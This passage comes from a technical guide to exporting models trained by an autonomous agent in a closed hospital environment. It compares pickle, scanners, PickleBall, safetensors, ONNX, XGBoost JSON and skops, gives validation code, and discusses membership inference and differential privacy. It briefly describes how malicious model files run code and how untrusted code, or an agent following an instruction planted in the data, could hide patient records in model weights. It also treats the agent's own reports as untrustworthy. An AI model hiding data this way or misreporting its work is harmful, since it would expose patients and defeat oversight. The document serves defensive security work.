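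Reading the instructions works for a small preprocessor, but a large model can have a very long list of them, and the reader has to know which names belong there. Hugging Face's scanner marked some imports as suspicious in a popular model from flair, a text-analysis library. Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's operations by hand and compare them with flair's source code to establish that it was harmless, which few users will do for every download.

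Model scanners automate the search with a denylist, a list of known dangerous calls. ModelScan inspects the file without running it, while ModelTracer loads the file and monitors the requests it makes to the operating system. Both depend on someone identifying each dangerous call in advance, and Python's libraries contain too many functions for anyone to list. ModelTracer raises an alarm for only four kinds of request, which cover starting programs, opening network connections and changing file permissions. It ignores ordinary file reads and writes, so it could miss a model that copied patient records into a shared folder.

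### Allowing only listed calls

An allowlist instead rejects every name that isn't on it. Programmers can add one in Python by overriding `find_class`, the method that looks up names during loading. An example in the Python documentation allows five simple built-in types and rejects `os.system` and `eval`, a function that runs any Python expression.

This is much safer than a denylist because a function nobody has thought about stays blocked. But a list that short also blocks every scikit-learn model. To load one, staff would have to add the classes and functions it uses from scikit-learn and NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, and judge whether each could do harm.

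PyTorch's developers have made that judgement for their own library. With the setting `weights_only=True`, the loading function `torch.load` accepts only a short list of names, mostly those it needs to rebuild weights. PyTorch added the setting in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

Weights-only loading rejects some harmless models because its list of allowed names is short. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that weights-only loading would reject. Many of the rejected names came from widely used libraries such as NumPy. A user can extend the list or turn the protection off, and some libraries turn it off for the user. Flair's loading function does this because flair's models don't load otherwise.

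A recipient with an up-to-date PyTorch may therefore be unprotected without knowing it. Before anyone runs the agent's inference script, staff should search it for `weights_only=False`, `joblib.load` and `pickle.load`. PyTorch's setting does not affect the last two.

#### The 2025 flaw

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even when loaded with `weights_only=True`, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. OSV lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, points out in an advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe. Users who followed the documentation were therefore exposed too.

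PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, but an agent's output can reintroduce it. If the agent chose PyTorch 2.5.1 for the conda environment in its output folder, anyone who installs that environment gets the vulnerable version, even if their machine already has a newer one. Staff should check the environment's PyTorch version before they release the folder.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) found in *ShadowPickle* that scanners are still unreliable and that weights-only loading can also fail. An up-to-date PyTorch therefore lowers the risk of opening a stranger's checkpoint but doesn't remove it.

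### PickleBall

PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues released in August 2025, generates a separate allowlist for each kind of model. Someone who loads a model usually knows which library it comes from and which class it should belong to. The library's source code shows what parts an object of that class can have, so a file that refers to anything else is suspicious.

#### Deriving the list

PickleBall reads the source code without running it, starting with the model's class and keeping a queue of further classes to examine. It produces a list of the names that a file may import and a shorter list of the functions that the file may call.

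If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to both lists, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it adds the class itself to the import list, and its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue. It examines each class only once and stops when the queue is empty.

Suppose a library defines a class `RiskModel` with two attributes, a `Scaler` and a `Tensor` that holds the weights. Only `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method, which returns the function `read_weights`. PickleBall puts `RiskModel` on the import list and queues `Scaler` and `Tensor`. It then adds `Scaler` to the import list and `read_weights` to both lists. No part of a `RiskModel` uses `os.system`, so it is on neither list and a file cannot call it.

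When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the lists. If the file names something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if a program tries to use it. PickleBall delays the error because Python programs can give an object attributes that aren't in its class definition, such as details of the training run. Twelve of the flair models in the test had such attributes and still loaded, since making a prediction did not involve them.

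#### The test

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless models, drawn from 16 libraries, and 84 malicious files. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. They counted a harmless model as correctly loaded only if it raised no error and produced the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
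|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, without running the file | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, while running the file | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | One allowlist for all models | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each class of model | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall and weights-only loading both blocked every malicious file, but PickleBall correctly loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for weights-only loading. Almost all of the difference comes from four libraries. Weights-only loading rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall also failed on two speech models that weights-only loading accepted, because they opened a second pickle while making a prediction.

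PickleBall's 79.8% depends heavily on which libraries are in the test. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, account for 44 of its 51 failures, mainly because their files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. If each library counts equally, the average rises to 87.7% for PickleBall and 75.0% for weights-only loading.

The scanners probably do worse in practice than in this test. Scanners had found nearly all the malicious files in the collection, so it leaves out those that no scanner has noticed. The two allowlists' perfect scores also warrant some caution, because the malicious files date from 2025 or earlier and few, if any, of their makers would have been trying to evade PickleBall.

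#### Costs and limits

PickleBall is fast. Deriving the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and users need to repeat this only when the library changes. Loading a model took a median of 0.42 milliseconds longer than with ordinary pickle. But PickleBall isn't yet fully automatic, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before it could analyse them.

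The lists are also much longer than necessary. Each allowed at least 61 functions, while the harmless models called between 2 and 11. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, though they knew of no such attack. PickleBall also does not examine the weights, so it cannot detect a backdoor in them.

For the hospital, the bigger problem is that PickleBall relies on the library's source code being trustworthy. Agents often define their own classes in the training script, and PickleBall would then derive its lists from code that no one has reviewed. The hospital could tell the agent to use only standard scikit-learn classes, but scikit-learn was not among the 16 libraries tested. Parts of scikit-learn are also compiled code, which is hard for PickleBall to analyze.

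### When pickle is defensible

Pickle is a reasonable choice when a file never crosses a trust boundary, meaning that whoever loads the file would let the program or person it came from run code on their machine. For example, one of the agent's scripts can pickle a half-trained model and another can load it in the same container, because a malicious pickle could do nothing there that the scripts couldn't do directly. The same is largely true for a researcher who trains a model with their own script and reopens it on the same computer, provided that nobody else can change the file.

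If the file has to sit on a shared drive in the meantime, the researcher can sign it. The Python documentation suggests `hmac`, a module that computes a code from the file and a secret key. Anyone with the key can then detect a change. But the signature doesn't prove that the file was harmless when it was signed. If the first hospital signed a pickle that its agent had produced, without reading the program inside, the file could still run harmful code when loaded.

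An agent's finished model crosses a trust boundary when it leaves the container. The hospital closed the container's network because it didn't trust the code inside, and that code wrote the model file. If someone opens the file on an ordinary computer, any code stored in it can reach the network and files that the container had blocked. The inference script in the same folder also needs review, but staff can at least read it as ordinary Python.

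The hospital can therefore let the agent use pickle for temporary files but should not release those files or open them outside the container. It should instruct the agent to save the final model and every preprocessor in a format such as safetensors, ONNX or skops.

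## Saving the model in a format that holds no code

Unlike pickle, some model formats limit what a file can contain. A safetensors file holds numbers, and an ONNX file holds numbers and a graph of defined operators. XGBoost's JSON format describes decision trees, and a skops file describes Python objects whose types the recipient has to approve.

These limits matter more than the file format. JSON, a plain-text notation for lists and named values, cannot run anything by itself, but a program that reads it can use it to decide which Python functions to call. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in skops and Keras, a neural network library that also describes its models in JSON. Each flaw let a malicious model run code during loading.

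Keras has a loading option called `safe_mode`, and the name leads people to trust it. In a survey of 53 practitioners, 44 worried about code execution with the option off, but only 8 did with it on. Keras's developers have fixed the reported flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treats `safe_mode` as a security boundary. The hospital should therefore export any Keras model to ONNX.

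### safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickled weights. The format stores tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and gives each one a name. Suppose a model has a single tensor called `w`, with two rows and three columns, containing the numbers 1 to 6. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, the data takes up 24 bytes. A short JSON header describes it:

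```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

`F32` means 32-bit floating-point numbers. The offsets give the start and end of the tensor within the data part of the file. The header is 57 bytes long, and the library pads it with spaces to 64, the next multiple of 8.

| Bytes | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Length of the padded header, lowest byte first | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00`, which is 64 |
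| 8–64 | Header | The 57 characters above |
| 65–71 | Padding | Seven spaces |
| 72–95 | Six numbers of 4 bytes each | From `00 00 80 3F` (1.0) to `00 00 C0 40` (6.0) |

No part of the header can name a function to call. When the safetensors library opens the file, the code in `tensor.rs` rejects headers of more than 100 million bytes and requires each tensor to start where the previous one ends. It then recalculates each tensor's size from its shape and number type, here 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. Finally, it checks that 8 + 64 + 24 equals the file's length of 96 bytes, so a single extra byte at the end causes an error.

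#### The 2023 audit

An early version of the safetensors library did not compare the declared sizes with the length of the file. An attacker could therefore append data to create a file that was also valid in another format, and two programs could read the same file as two different models. Size calculations could also overflow, giving results too large for the computer to store correctly. Trail of Bits, a security company, discovered the missing check in March 2023, when two of its consultants spent a week reviewing the library for the research group EleutherAI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of them of high severity.

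According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, and the developers fixed the missing validation. The current code also stops with an error if a size calculation overflows. The audit was short and is now more than three years old, but the format is simple enough to leave little room for serious flaws.

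Some of the auditors' concerns still apply. They recommended replacing JSON because different programs can interpret an unusual header differently, but the format still uses it. Using the official library at both hospitals avoids most of these differences, although the library doesn't check that the header begins with a brace, as the safetensors specification requires. The library also accepts infinite values and "not a number", which can make a model's predictions meaningless, so staff should check for them separately.

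#### What the recipient has to add

The file contains weights but not the calculation that uses them. For a neural network in PyTorch, the recipient also needs the Python class that defines the network, which the agent will often have written. Digregorio and colleagues point out that with weights-only formats, the question becomes whether to trust this code. If the network has a standard design, the recipient can use the class from a well-known library. Otherwise, staff have to review the agent's class or export the network to ONNX.

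A safetensors file can also contain text, in the tensors' names and an optional metadata field. This text cannot run as code, but the agent could have put patient details in it, so staff should read it before releasing the file.

### ONNX

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores the calculation together with the numbers, as a graph in which each node applies one operator, such as matrix multiplication, to the results of earlier nodes. For a logistic regression on the hospital's table, standard operators can fill in missing laboratory values, scale the numeric columns, turn diagnosis codes into columns of zeros and ones, multiply each value by its weight, add the products, and convert the sum into a probability.

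The recipient needs a runtime, a program that carries out the operators, but no Python code from the agent. ONNX groups its operators into numbered sets, and its *API Reference* lists 28 as the newest set for version 1.23.0. The second hospital's runtime has to support the set that the file uses, so it's safest to agree on the set beforehand.

Digregorio and colleagues note that scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the most secure of its saving options. The format's main drawback is its limited flexibility, since the converter does not support many scikit-learn models, and scikit-learn recommends the format only for making predictions, not for further training.

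#### Custom operators

A model can use operators from outside the standard sets. Some are defined in the file as functions built from standard operators, and these add little risk. Others need a separate compiled library. Installing one to open a model brings back the risk of running untrusted code, because the library can do anything on the recipient's machine.

ONNX groups operators into namespaces called domains, as mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* explains. Staff can allow only the two domains they need, `ai.onnx` for general calculations and `ai.onnx.ml` for decision trees and common preprocessing, and reject files that use any other. ONNX's checker validates models against the ONNX specification, but by default it accepts operators from unrecognized domains.

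#### External files

ONNX can keep large weights in separate files. The model file then gives the location of each one, and `onnx.load` automatically reads those in the same folder, according to ONNX's *External Data*. An attacker can try to make the model file point to a private file instead.

ONNX's developers have had to close this gap repeatedly. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) that versions 1.4.0 to 1.15.0 could read files outside the model's folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) describes a later bypass using a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) reports that the library also did not detect hard links, which are second names for the same file. Version 1.21.0 fixed both problems.

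These flaws let a model read files but not run code. The files' contents would enter the model as weights, and would leave the machine only if someone shared the model or its output. OSV lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10 for the first symbolic-link flaw but 5.5 for a very similar one in *CVE-2026-34447* (2026). The lower score is for an attack that requires a user to open a file on their own machine, which fits the second hospital better. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations in specific settings, but that nobody had observed a real attack.

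OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026) describes a flaw in saving models rather than loading them. Before version 1.21.0, if a user saved external weights to a folder that an attacker could write to, the attacker could redirect the data into another of the user's files. The agent can write to its output folder, so staff should save converted models in a new folder that the agent has never had access to.

For the readmission model, the simplest solution is to ban external data files, because the whole model should easily fit in a single file. The ban also avoids relying on protections that vary between operating systems. ONNX's *External Data Security* notes that the project skips its tests for symbolic and hard links on Windows.

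### XGBoost's JSON format

XGBoost is a library for boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. All its tree models have the same basic structure, so the file needs only the numbers that describe the trees and a few settings. Suppose one tree lowers a patient's score by 0.2 if the patient is under 70 and raises it by 0.3 otherwise. The core of its JSON looks like this:

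```json
{"split_indices":    [0, 0, 0],
 "split_conditions": [70, -0.2, 0.3],
 "left_children":    [1, -1, -1],
 "right_children":   [2, -1, -1]}
```

The first entry in each list describes node 0, which compares the patient's age (column 0) with 70. Patients under 70 go to node 1 and the others to node 2. A child number of -1 means the tree ends at that node, and the node's entry in `split_conditions` is then the change in the score. XGBoost adds up the changes from all the trees and converts the total into a probability.

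The recipient needs only the XGBoost library. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the format saves no executable code, but it omits some training settings, such as maximum tree depth. XGBoost's documentation suggests pickle for people who need those settings to resume training. The second hospital only wants predictions, so it doesn't need them. If the agent trained the model with a custom loss function, the file omits that function too, and XGBoost may return raw scores instead of probabilities.

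A tree made only of numbers can still be unsafe if the numbers are wrong. According to skops' *Changelog*, scikit-learn does not check the node numbers in its trees, and a bad one can crash the program during a prediction. XGBoost's files contain similar numbers, so it may have the same weakness. That is a good reason to use a current version and to open the file in a closed container first.

### skops

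The skops library saves scikit-learn models without pickle. A `.skops` file is a ZIP archive containing a JSON description of the model's Python objects. According to the skops documentation, the format supports the vast majority of scikit-learn models and preprocessors, and most NumPy functions, but not custom Python functions. The recipient needs scikit-learn, preferably the version used to train the model, because behaviour can change between versions.

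Before loading the file, the recipient uses skops to list the types in it that skops doesn't trust by default. The recipient reviews the list and passes the approved types to the loading function. Recipients may be tempted to approve everything, and skops' own example passes the whole list straight back. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) showed that a malicious file could run code if the recipient did this. Version 0.10 removed the setting that trusted all types at once, and the documentation warns against approving a list unread, but users can still do so.

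It is safer to decide which types are acceptable before looking at the file:

```python
from skops.io import get_untrusted_types, load

allowed = {"sklearn.tree._tree.Tree"}     # decided before the run
found = set(get_untrusted_types(file="forest.skops"))
if not found <= allowed:
    raise SystemExit(f"not approved: {found - allowed}")
model = load("forest.skops", trusted=sorted(found))
```

The one type on this list stores the trees of a random forest. Skops stopped trusting it by default in version 0.15 because of the unchecked node numbers. Anyone who loads a forest from a skops file therefore has to accept the risk of a crash.

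Careful approval has not always been enough. In two of the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found, the types a user reviewed did not match what the file would call. Version 0.12.0 fixed both. In a third, the function that creates a model card, a document describing the model, could load a pickle without warning. It needed another fix, in version 0.13.0. Version 0.15 then fixed a case in which a file could specify a NumPy function to call even though the list of untrusted types was empty. It also fixed the `skops update` command, which had trusted every type in a file.

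With permission from Hugging Face, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded malicious files that exploited the first two flaws. The site labelled both files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported skops. A name ending in `.skops` also doesn't prove that a file is in the skops format. One scanner missed an ordinary malicious pickle when its name ended in `.skops` but detected the same file when its name ended in `.pkl`.

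The skops developers consider their loader ready for production but still advise users to load files only from sources they trust. That makes skops the weakest of the four options for an agent's model, but it is much better than pickle and worth using when a scikit-learn model won't convert to ONNX.

### Matching the format to the model

The file format depends largely on which model the agent chooses. In the benchmark runs by Martinek and colleagues, Agentomics most often built ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. The ensembles included XGBoost models, random forests and custom combinations. Agentomics also built neural networks and simpler models such as linear regression.

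| The agent's model | First choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | ONNX | safetensors, with reviewed code for the network |
| Boosted trees from XGBoost | XGBoost JSON | ONNX |
| Random forest or logistic regression | ONNX | skops, with a fixed list of approved types |
| Custom ensemble | A separate file for each member, and short reviewed code that combines them | A simpler model from the same run |

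Custom ensembles can take a lot of work to export. On a dataset of RNA pairs, the best Agentomics run ended with a weighted combination of five ensembles from five different passes, which scored 0.880, compared with 0.860 for the best human result. Combining the ensembles' outputs takes only a few lines of code, but staff would have to export and check every model inside them, along with its preprocessing.

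A hospital might reasonably give up a small gain like that for a model that fits in one file. Martinek and colleagues had Agentomics try only simple models in its first four passes, and users can change this number. The hospital should keep the files and scores from these passes so that it can fall back on a simple model.

One-fifth of the final models in the benchmark also used a pre-trained biomedical model to turn sequences or molecules into numbers. In these cases, the recipient needs the same version of the pre-trained model too. Staff can supply its name and hash, and its weights should be in safetensors format.

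### Custom preprocessing

Preprocessing is the usual obstacle to a clean export, because agents often write their own functions for it. The hospital's table might list a patient's diagnosis codes in one cell, separated by semicolons. The agent could write a Python function that splits them, shortens each code to its first three characters and counts the codes in each group. The converter from scikit-learn to ONNX cannot translate such a function automatically, and skops cannot save it.

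It is usually best to rewrite the step in supported operators. Before the run, staff could replace the diagnoses cell with one yes-or-no column per diagnosis group, so the agent would not need a custom function. The second hospital would have to prepare its table the same way. Rewriting takes time and can introduce mistakes, but the final file contains the whole calculation and needs no Python from the agent.

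If a step is hard to rewrite, the hospital can keep it as code that staff have reviewed. This works well for a short function that uses only its input and a few constants, such as the median of each laboratory value. The constants can go in the script, where a reviewer will see them. MLflow, a platform for managing models, lets users save a scikit-learn model in skops format and list a custom class as trusted. The file contains the class's name and fitted values but not its code, so a recipient who approves the name is trusting whatever code defines the class on their machine, and that code still needs review.

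The hospital should reject the model if the preprocessing is too long to review properly or works only from a pickle. Another pass from the same run may well have produced a model with a similar score. Staff should also ask whether each additional file is necessary. For example, MLflow still uses pickle for SHAP explainers, which show how much each column contributed to a prediction. The first hospital can leave the explainer out, and the second can create its own from the model.

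### Exporting the readmission model

#### Stating the formats before the run

If the agent learns about the permitted formats only at the end, its best model may be impossible to export. Staff can state the rules beforehand in the dataset description:

The final model should be in ONNX format, or in XGBoost JSON if it is an XGBoost model. The ONNX file should include the fitted preprocessing where possible, and any other preprocessing should go in one short Python file that uses only NumPy and pandas. The model folder should not contain pickle or joblib files.

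Staff should add `onnx`, `onnxruntime`, `skl2onnx` (the scikit-learn converter) and `safetensors` to the offline mirror so that the agent has the tools to follow these rules.

The training script should export the model directly from memory. If only a pickle exists, converting it means loading it, which can run malicious code. The skops documentation gives this warning about its own conversion command, and the Trail of Bits audit found that safetensors' tool for converting PyTorch files could also run arbitrary code. Staff should therefore do any conversion inside the closed container and leave the pickle there. Kellas and colleagues found that model publishers often keep the old pickle next to the safetensors version, where someone can still load it by mistake.

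#### Validating the files

The agent's own report that it used the right format is not enough. Staff need a program that the agent did not write and cannot change. The one below accepts ONNX, safetensors and XGBoost files, and stops at the first problem:

```python
# /srv/checks/validate.py
import pathlib, stat, sys
import numpy as np, onnx, xgboost
from onnx.external_data_helper import _get_all_tensors, uses_external_data
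from safetensors.numpy import load_file

def need(condition, problem):
    if not condition:
        sys.exit(problem)

def check_onnx(path):
    model = onnx.load(path, load_external_data=False)
    need(not any(map(uses_external_data, _get_all_tensors(model))),
         "weights in another file")
    need(not model.functions, "custom functions")
    domains = {entry.domain for entry in model.opset_import}
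    need(domains <= {"", "ai.onnx", "ai.onnx.ml"}, f"operators: {domains}")
    onnx.checker.check_model(model)

def check_safetensors(path):
    for name, values in load_file(path).items():
        need(np.isfinite(values).all(), f"{name}: a value is not finite")

def check_xgboost(path):
    xgboost.Booster(model_file=path)      # fails if XGBoost cannot read it

checks = {".onnx": check_onnx, ".safetensors": check_safetensors,
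          ".json": check_xgboost}
files = [p for p in pathlib.Path(sys.argv[1]).rglob("*")
         if p.is_symlink() or not p.is_dir()]
need(files, "no model files")
for path in files:
    info = path.lstat()
    need(stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode) and info.st_nlink == 1,
         f"{path}: a link or special file")
    need(path.suffix in checks, f"{path}: format not permitted")
    checks[path.suffix](path)
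```

The program uses a file's extension only to choose which check to run. A renamed pickle fails that check because the library cannot read it as the expected format. In ONNX, an empty domain name means the same as `ai.onnx`. For simplicity, the program also rejects functions built from standard operators, although these are usually harmless.

The libraries that read the files may have flaws of their own, like the one in Ollama's code for reading model files. Staff should therefore run the validation in a new container without a network, using an image they built themselves:

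```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --user 1500:1500 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges --memory 8g \
  --volume /srv/job/out/model:/model:ro --volume /srv/checks:/checks:ro \
  "$CHECK_IMAGE" python3 /checks/validate.py /model
```

The hospital can also run this program after every pass. If staff modify the harness to send the program's error messages to the agent, the agent will have time to fix a model saved in the wrong format.

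#### Comparing predictions

A valid file can still give wrong predictions. For example, a converter might treat a missing laboratory value as zero where the original model used the median. Staff should run the original model in the closed container on all validation patients, run the exported model on the same patients, and compare the two predictions for each one. They should add invented patients to cover unusual cases, such as missing values, very high ages and diagnosis codes absent from the training data.

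Comparing overall accuracy would miss too many conversion errors. If the conversion gave wrong predictions for 10 of 1,000 patients, accuracy would change by at most one percentage point and might not change at all.

The permitted difference depends on the format. With XGBoost JSON, skops, or safetensors and the original network code, the same library does the same calculation with the same numbers, so the predictions should be identical on the same machine. An ONNX runtime is a different program and often uses 32-bit numbers where scikit-learn uses 64-bit ones. A reasonable limit there is a difference of 0.00001 in any patient's predicted probability:

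```python
np.testing.assert_allclose(after, before, rtol=0, atol=1e-5, equal_nan=False)
```

Random forests can exceed this limit even when the conversion is correct. Each tree compares a patient's values with thresholds, and a tiny rounding difference can move a value across a threshold. In a forest of 100 trees, a different result from one tree can change the predicted probability by up to 0.01, which is 1,000 times the limit.

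Staff should set the limit before they see the results, and investigate each patient whose difference exceeds it instead of raising it. If the patient's value lies almost exactly on a threshold, they can record and accept the difference, or export the model again with 64-bit numbers if the converter supports them. Differences mainly in patients with missing values or rare diagnoses point to a preprocessing error, which staff need to fix before release. A close match shows only that the exported model behaves like the original on these rows, so it does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the weights.

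## Checking what the released files reveal about the data

An ONNX file that passes the checks in the previous section should not run code on the second hospital's computer, but it can still contain patient data, because ages, laboratory values and diagnosis codes can all be stored as numbers. The closed network does not stop this data from leaving, because staff carry the approved files out themselves.

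Data can get into the released files in three ways. A program can copy rows into them, ordinary training can leave traces of individual patients in the model, and malicious code can hide data in the model's weights.

### Plain copies

Copies of the data are probably the most common leak and the easiest to prevent. The tables in Agentomics' output folder are the obvious example, but other files can hold patient data too. A PDF report may include a scatter plot with one point per patient, or a table with a count of 1. Logs contain whatever the scripts printed. When the agent looks for patterns in the model's errors, it may describe a patient whose outcome the model got wrong.

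Scripts can also contain patient data, for example in a comment explaining why the code treats one patient number differently. NHS England's export rules, *output your results*, ban personal information in code and comments. They also allow only 11 file types, including JSON and Python scripts but no dedicated model format. An XGBoost model saved as JSON would therefore meet the file-type rule and an ONNX model would not, although neither is more likely than the other to reveal patient data.

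Fitted preprocessors store values from the training data, which is easy to overlook. An encoder that turns postcodes into columns stores every postcode in the training data, even if only one patient lives there. A scaler may store the highest age. If the agent turned the free-text notes into word counts, the stored vocabulary can include surnames. Converting the preprocessor to ONNX copies these values into the new file. Staff should group rare categories and remove the notes before the run, then read the values stored in the finished preprocessor.

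Some types of model contain training rows by design. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a new patient's outcome from the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep those patients' rows. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two groups with a boundary and often stores its support vectors, the training rows that determine that boundary. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) names both types as models that already reveal parts of their training data. Scaling the values before training hides little, because anyone with the preprocessor can reverse the scaling.

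Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model for tables, raise the same problem. Their weights stay fixed, and they make predictions from labelled example rows that the user supplies each time. To give the second hospital a working model, the first hospital would have to send patients' rows with it.

*Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) gives two options for models that store data. The owner can anonymise the training data and remove stored rows where possible, or keep the model and let trusted users send it queries. For predicting readmission, it is simpler to choose another type of model.

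Decision trees can single out patients too. By default, scikit-learn allows a leaf to contain only one training patient. The path to that leaf describes the patient, and the value in the leaf gives the outcome. Staff can require at least ten patients per leaf, but someone who combines many trees may still be able to narrow a group down to one person. XGBoost's default is somewhat safer because each leaf needs a total weight of at least 1. In a yes-or-no prediction, a patient normally contributes at most 0.25, so a leaf holds at least four patients.

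### What ordinary training memorises

A neural network can memorise information about individual patients, even though it is not designed to store rows of its training data. Training reduces the model's error on those rows. A rule that fits many patients is enough for a typical patient, but if a patient has a unique combination of diagnoses, the model may only be able to reduce its error by learning that patient's outcome.

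*The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports that deep learning models, particularly generative ones, often memorise rare details unrelated to their task. This happens while their error on test data is still falling, so stopping training before the model overfits (fits the training data at the expense of new cases) does not fully prevent it. The researchers planted made-up records, called canaries, in the training data and measured how strongly the model had memorised them. The hospital's marked patient could serve as a canary, though staff would need several for a useful measurement.

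A readmission model returns only a probability, so it cannot reproduce a patient's note as a text generator might, but it can still be used for attribute inference. Someone who knows most of a patient's row can try every possible value for a missing field, such as a diagnosis, and see which one makes the model most confident.

An attacker can guess a patient's diagnosis correctly even if the model has not memorised that patient. The model may have learned that a certain laboratory value usually accompanies the diagnosis, which also helps with guesses about people who were never in the table. SACRO-ML, a toolkit for checking models before release, therefore compares the training records with test records the model was not trained on. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) defines the toolkit's risk ratio as the share of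 vulnerable records in the training data divided by the share in the test data. If the attack correctly completes 12% of training records and 8% of test records, the ratio is 1.5. The toolkit treats a ratio above 1 as a leak, but in a small table a slight excess can be due to chance.

### How much a model can carry

Song and colleagues showed in 2017 that untrusted training code, even without a network connection, can hide training data in a model's weights with almost no loss of accuracy. At the hospital, such code could come from a malicious package or from an agent that followed an instruction in the data.

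The number of parameters limits how much data a model can store. One million parameters of 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. The hospital's table is 0.6 megabytes, so the parameters have room for more than six copies. A usable model could store less, since it also has to make good predictions, but the table would need only a small part of the model's full capacity.

Smaller models reduce the possible damage. A logistic regression with 200 parameters takes up 800 bytes, enough for only six complete rows of 120 characters. However, recording whether each of 5,000 patients returned takes one bit per patient, or 625 bytes in total. Even this model could in principle carry one sensitive fact about every patient, so a size limit cannot rule out a leak.

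A limit is still useful because it works even if nobody detects the hidden data. Staff should set it before the run and apply it to the whole file, including names, metadata and any numbers the model does not use. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 also halves how much data they can hold, and staff can check whether the predictions are still good enough.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has most or all of the record and examines how the model responds to it, because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. A successful attack on the readmission model would reveal that someone had been an inpatient at the hospital. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, the attack would reveal a diagnosis.

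The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is a widely used test of whether a person's record was in a model's training data. The tester trains many models on similar data, half with the record and half without it, and measures how each one responds to the record. The tester then checks which half the released model's response resembles more closely.

#### Measuring the risk

An attack's average accuracy over all patients can hide a serious leak. If the attack identifies 20 of 5,000 patients with near certainty and guesses at random for the rest, that average is barely above chance. *Finding Connections* (2026) therefore uses the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as its main measure. The true positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other people whom it wrongly identifies.

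The attack's usefulness also depends on how many candidates were in the table to begin with. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, calculate precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, as follows:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of candidates who were in the training data, and TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. Suppose an attacker has records of 50,000 people, including all 5,000 in the hospital's table, so p is 10%. An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% correctly identifies 500 people and wrongly identifies 450, for a precision of 53%. If the FPR falls to 0.1%, the attack wrongly identifies only 45 people and the precision rises to 92%.

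#### How serious is it?

Jebreel and colleagues consider an attack a genuine threat only if its precision is at least 95% when p is 10%, because otherwise the people it identifies can plausibly deny that they were in the data. It must also work with a reasonable amount of computation on an accurate model that is not overfitted. They reviewed influential attacks on neural network classifiers and concluded that these pose only a weak threat under realistic conditions.

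They also argue that membership inference cannot reveal an unknown attribute with certainty unless the data covers the whole population, because otherwise someone outside the data might match the same description. If the data does cover everyone, each person's membership is already known.

This is a good reason not to panic over a high average score in a laboratory test, but it is less reassuring for the hospital. If the table includes every patient discharged in a given year, a neighbour who knows that someone stayed there that year knows they are in the table, and attribute inference may then reveal their diagnosis. An attacker may also start with a strong suspicion. If p is 50%, the attack with a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 91%, and an employer or insurer might act on much weaker evidence.

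Results for tables are also less reassuring than the review. *TabPATE* (2026) tested whether tabular foundation models reveal which records they received as examples. Attackers saw either the predicted label alone or the label with its probability, and they either only observed or also added their own examples. Membership leaked in all four settings, and more capable attackers did better. Unlike XGBoost, these models use the private rows at prediction time, so the results do not give a leakage rate for an XGBoost model, and the hospital needs to test its own.

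### Differential privacy

Attack tests can miss attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn from one patient's presence in the data. It adds random noise, usually during training.

Let D be the hospital's table, D′ the same table without one patient, and M the training procedure, which can produce a different model each time because of the noise. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every set S of possible models and every such pair of tables, in either order:

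Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

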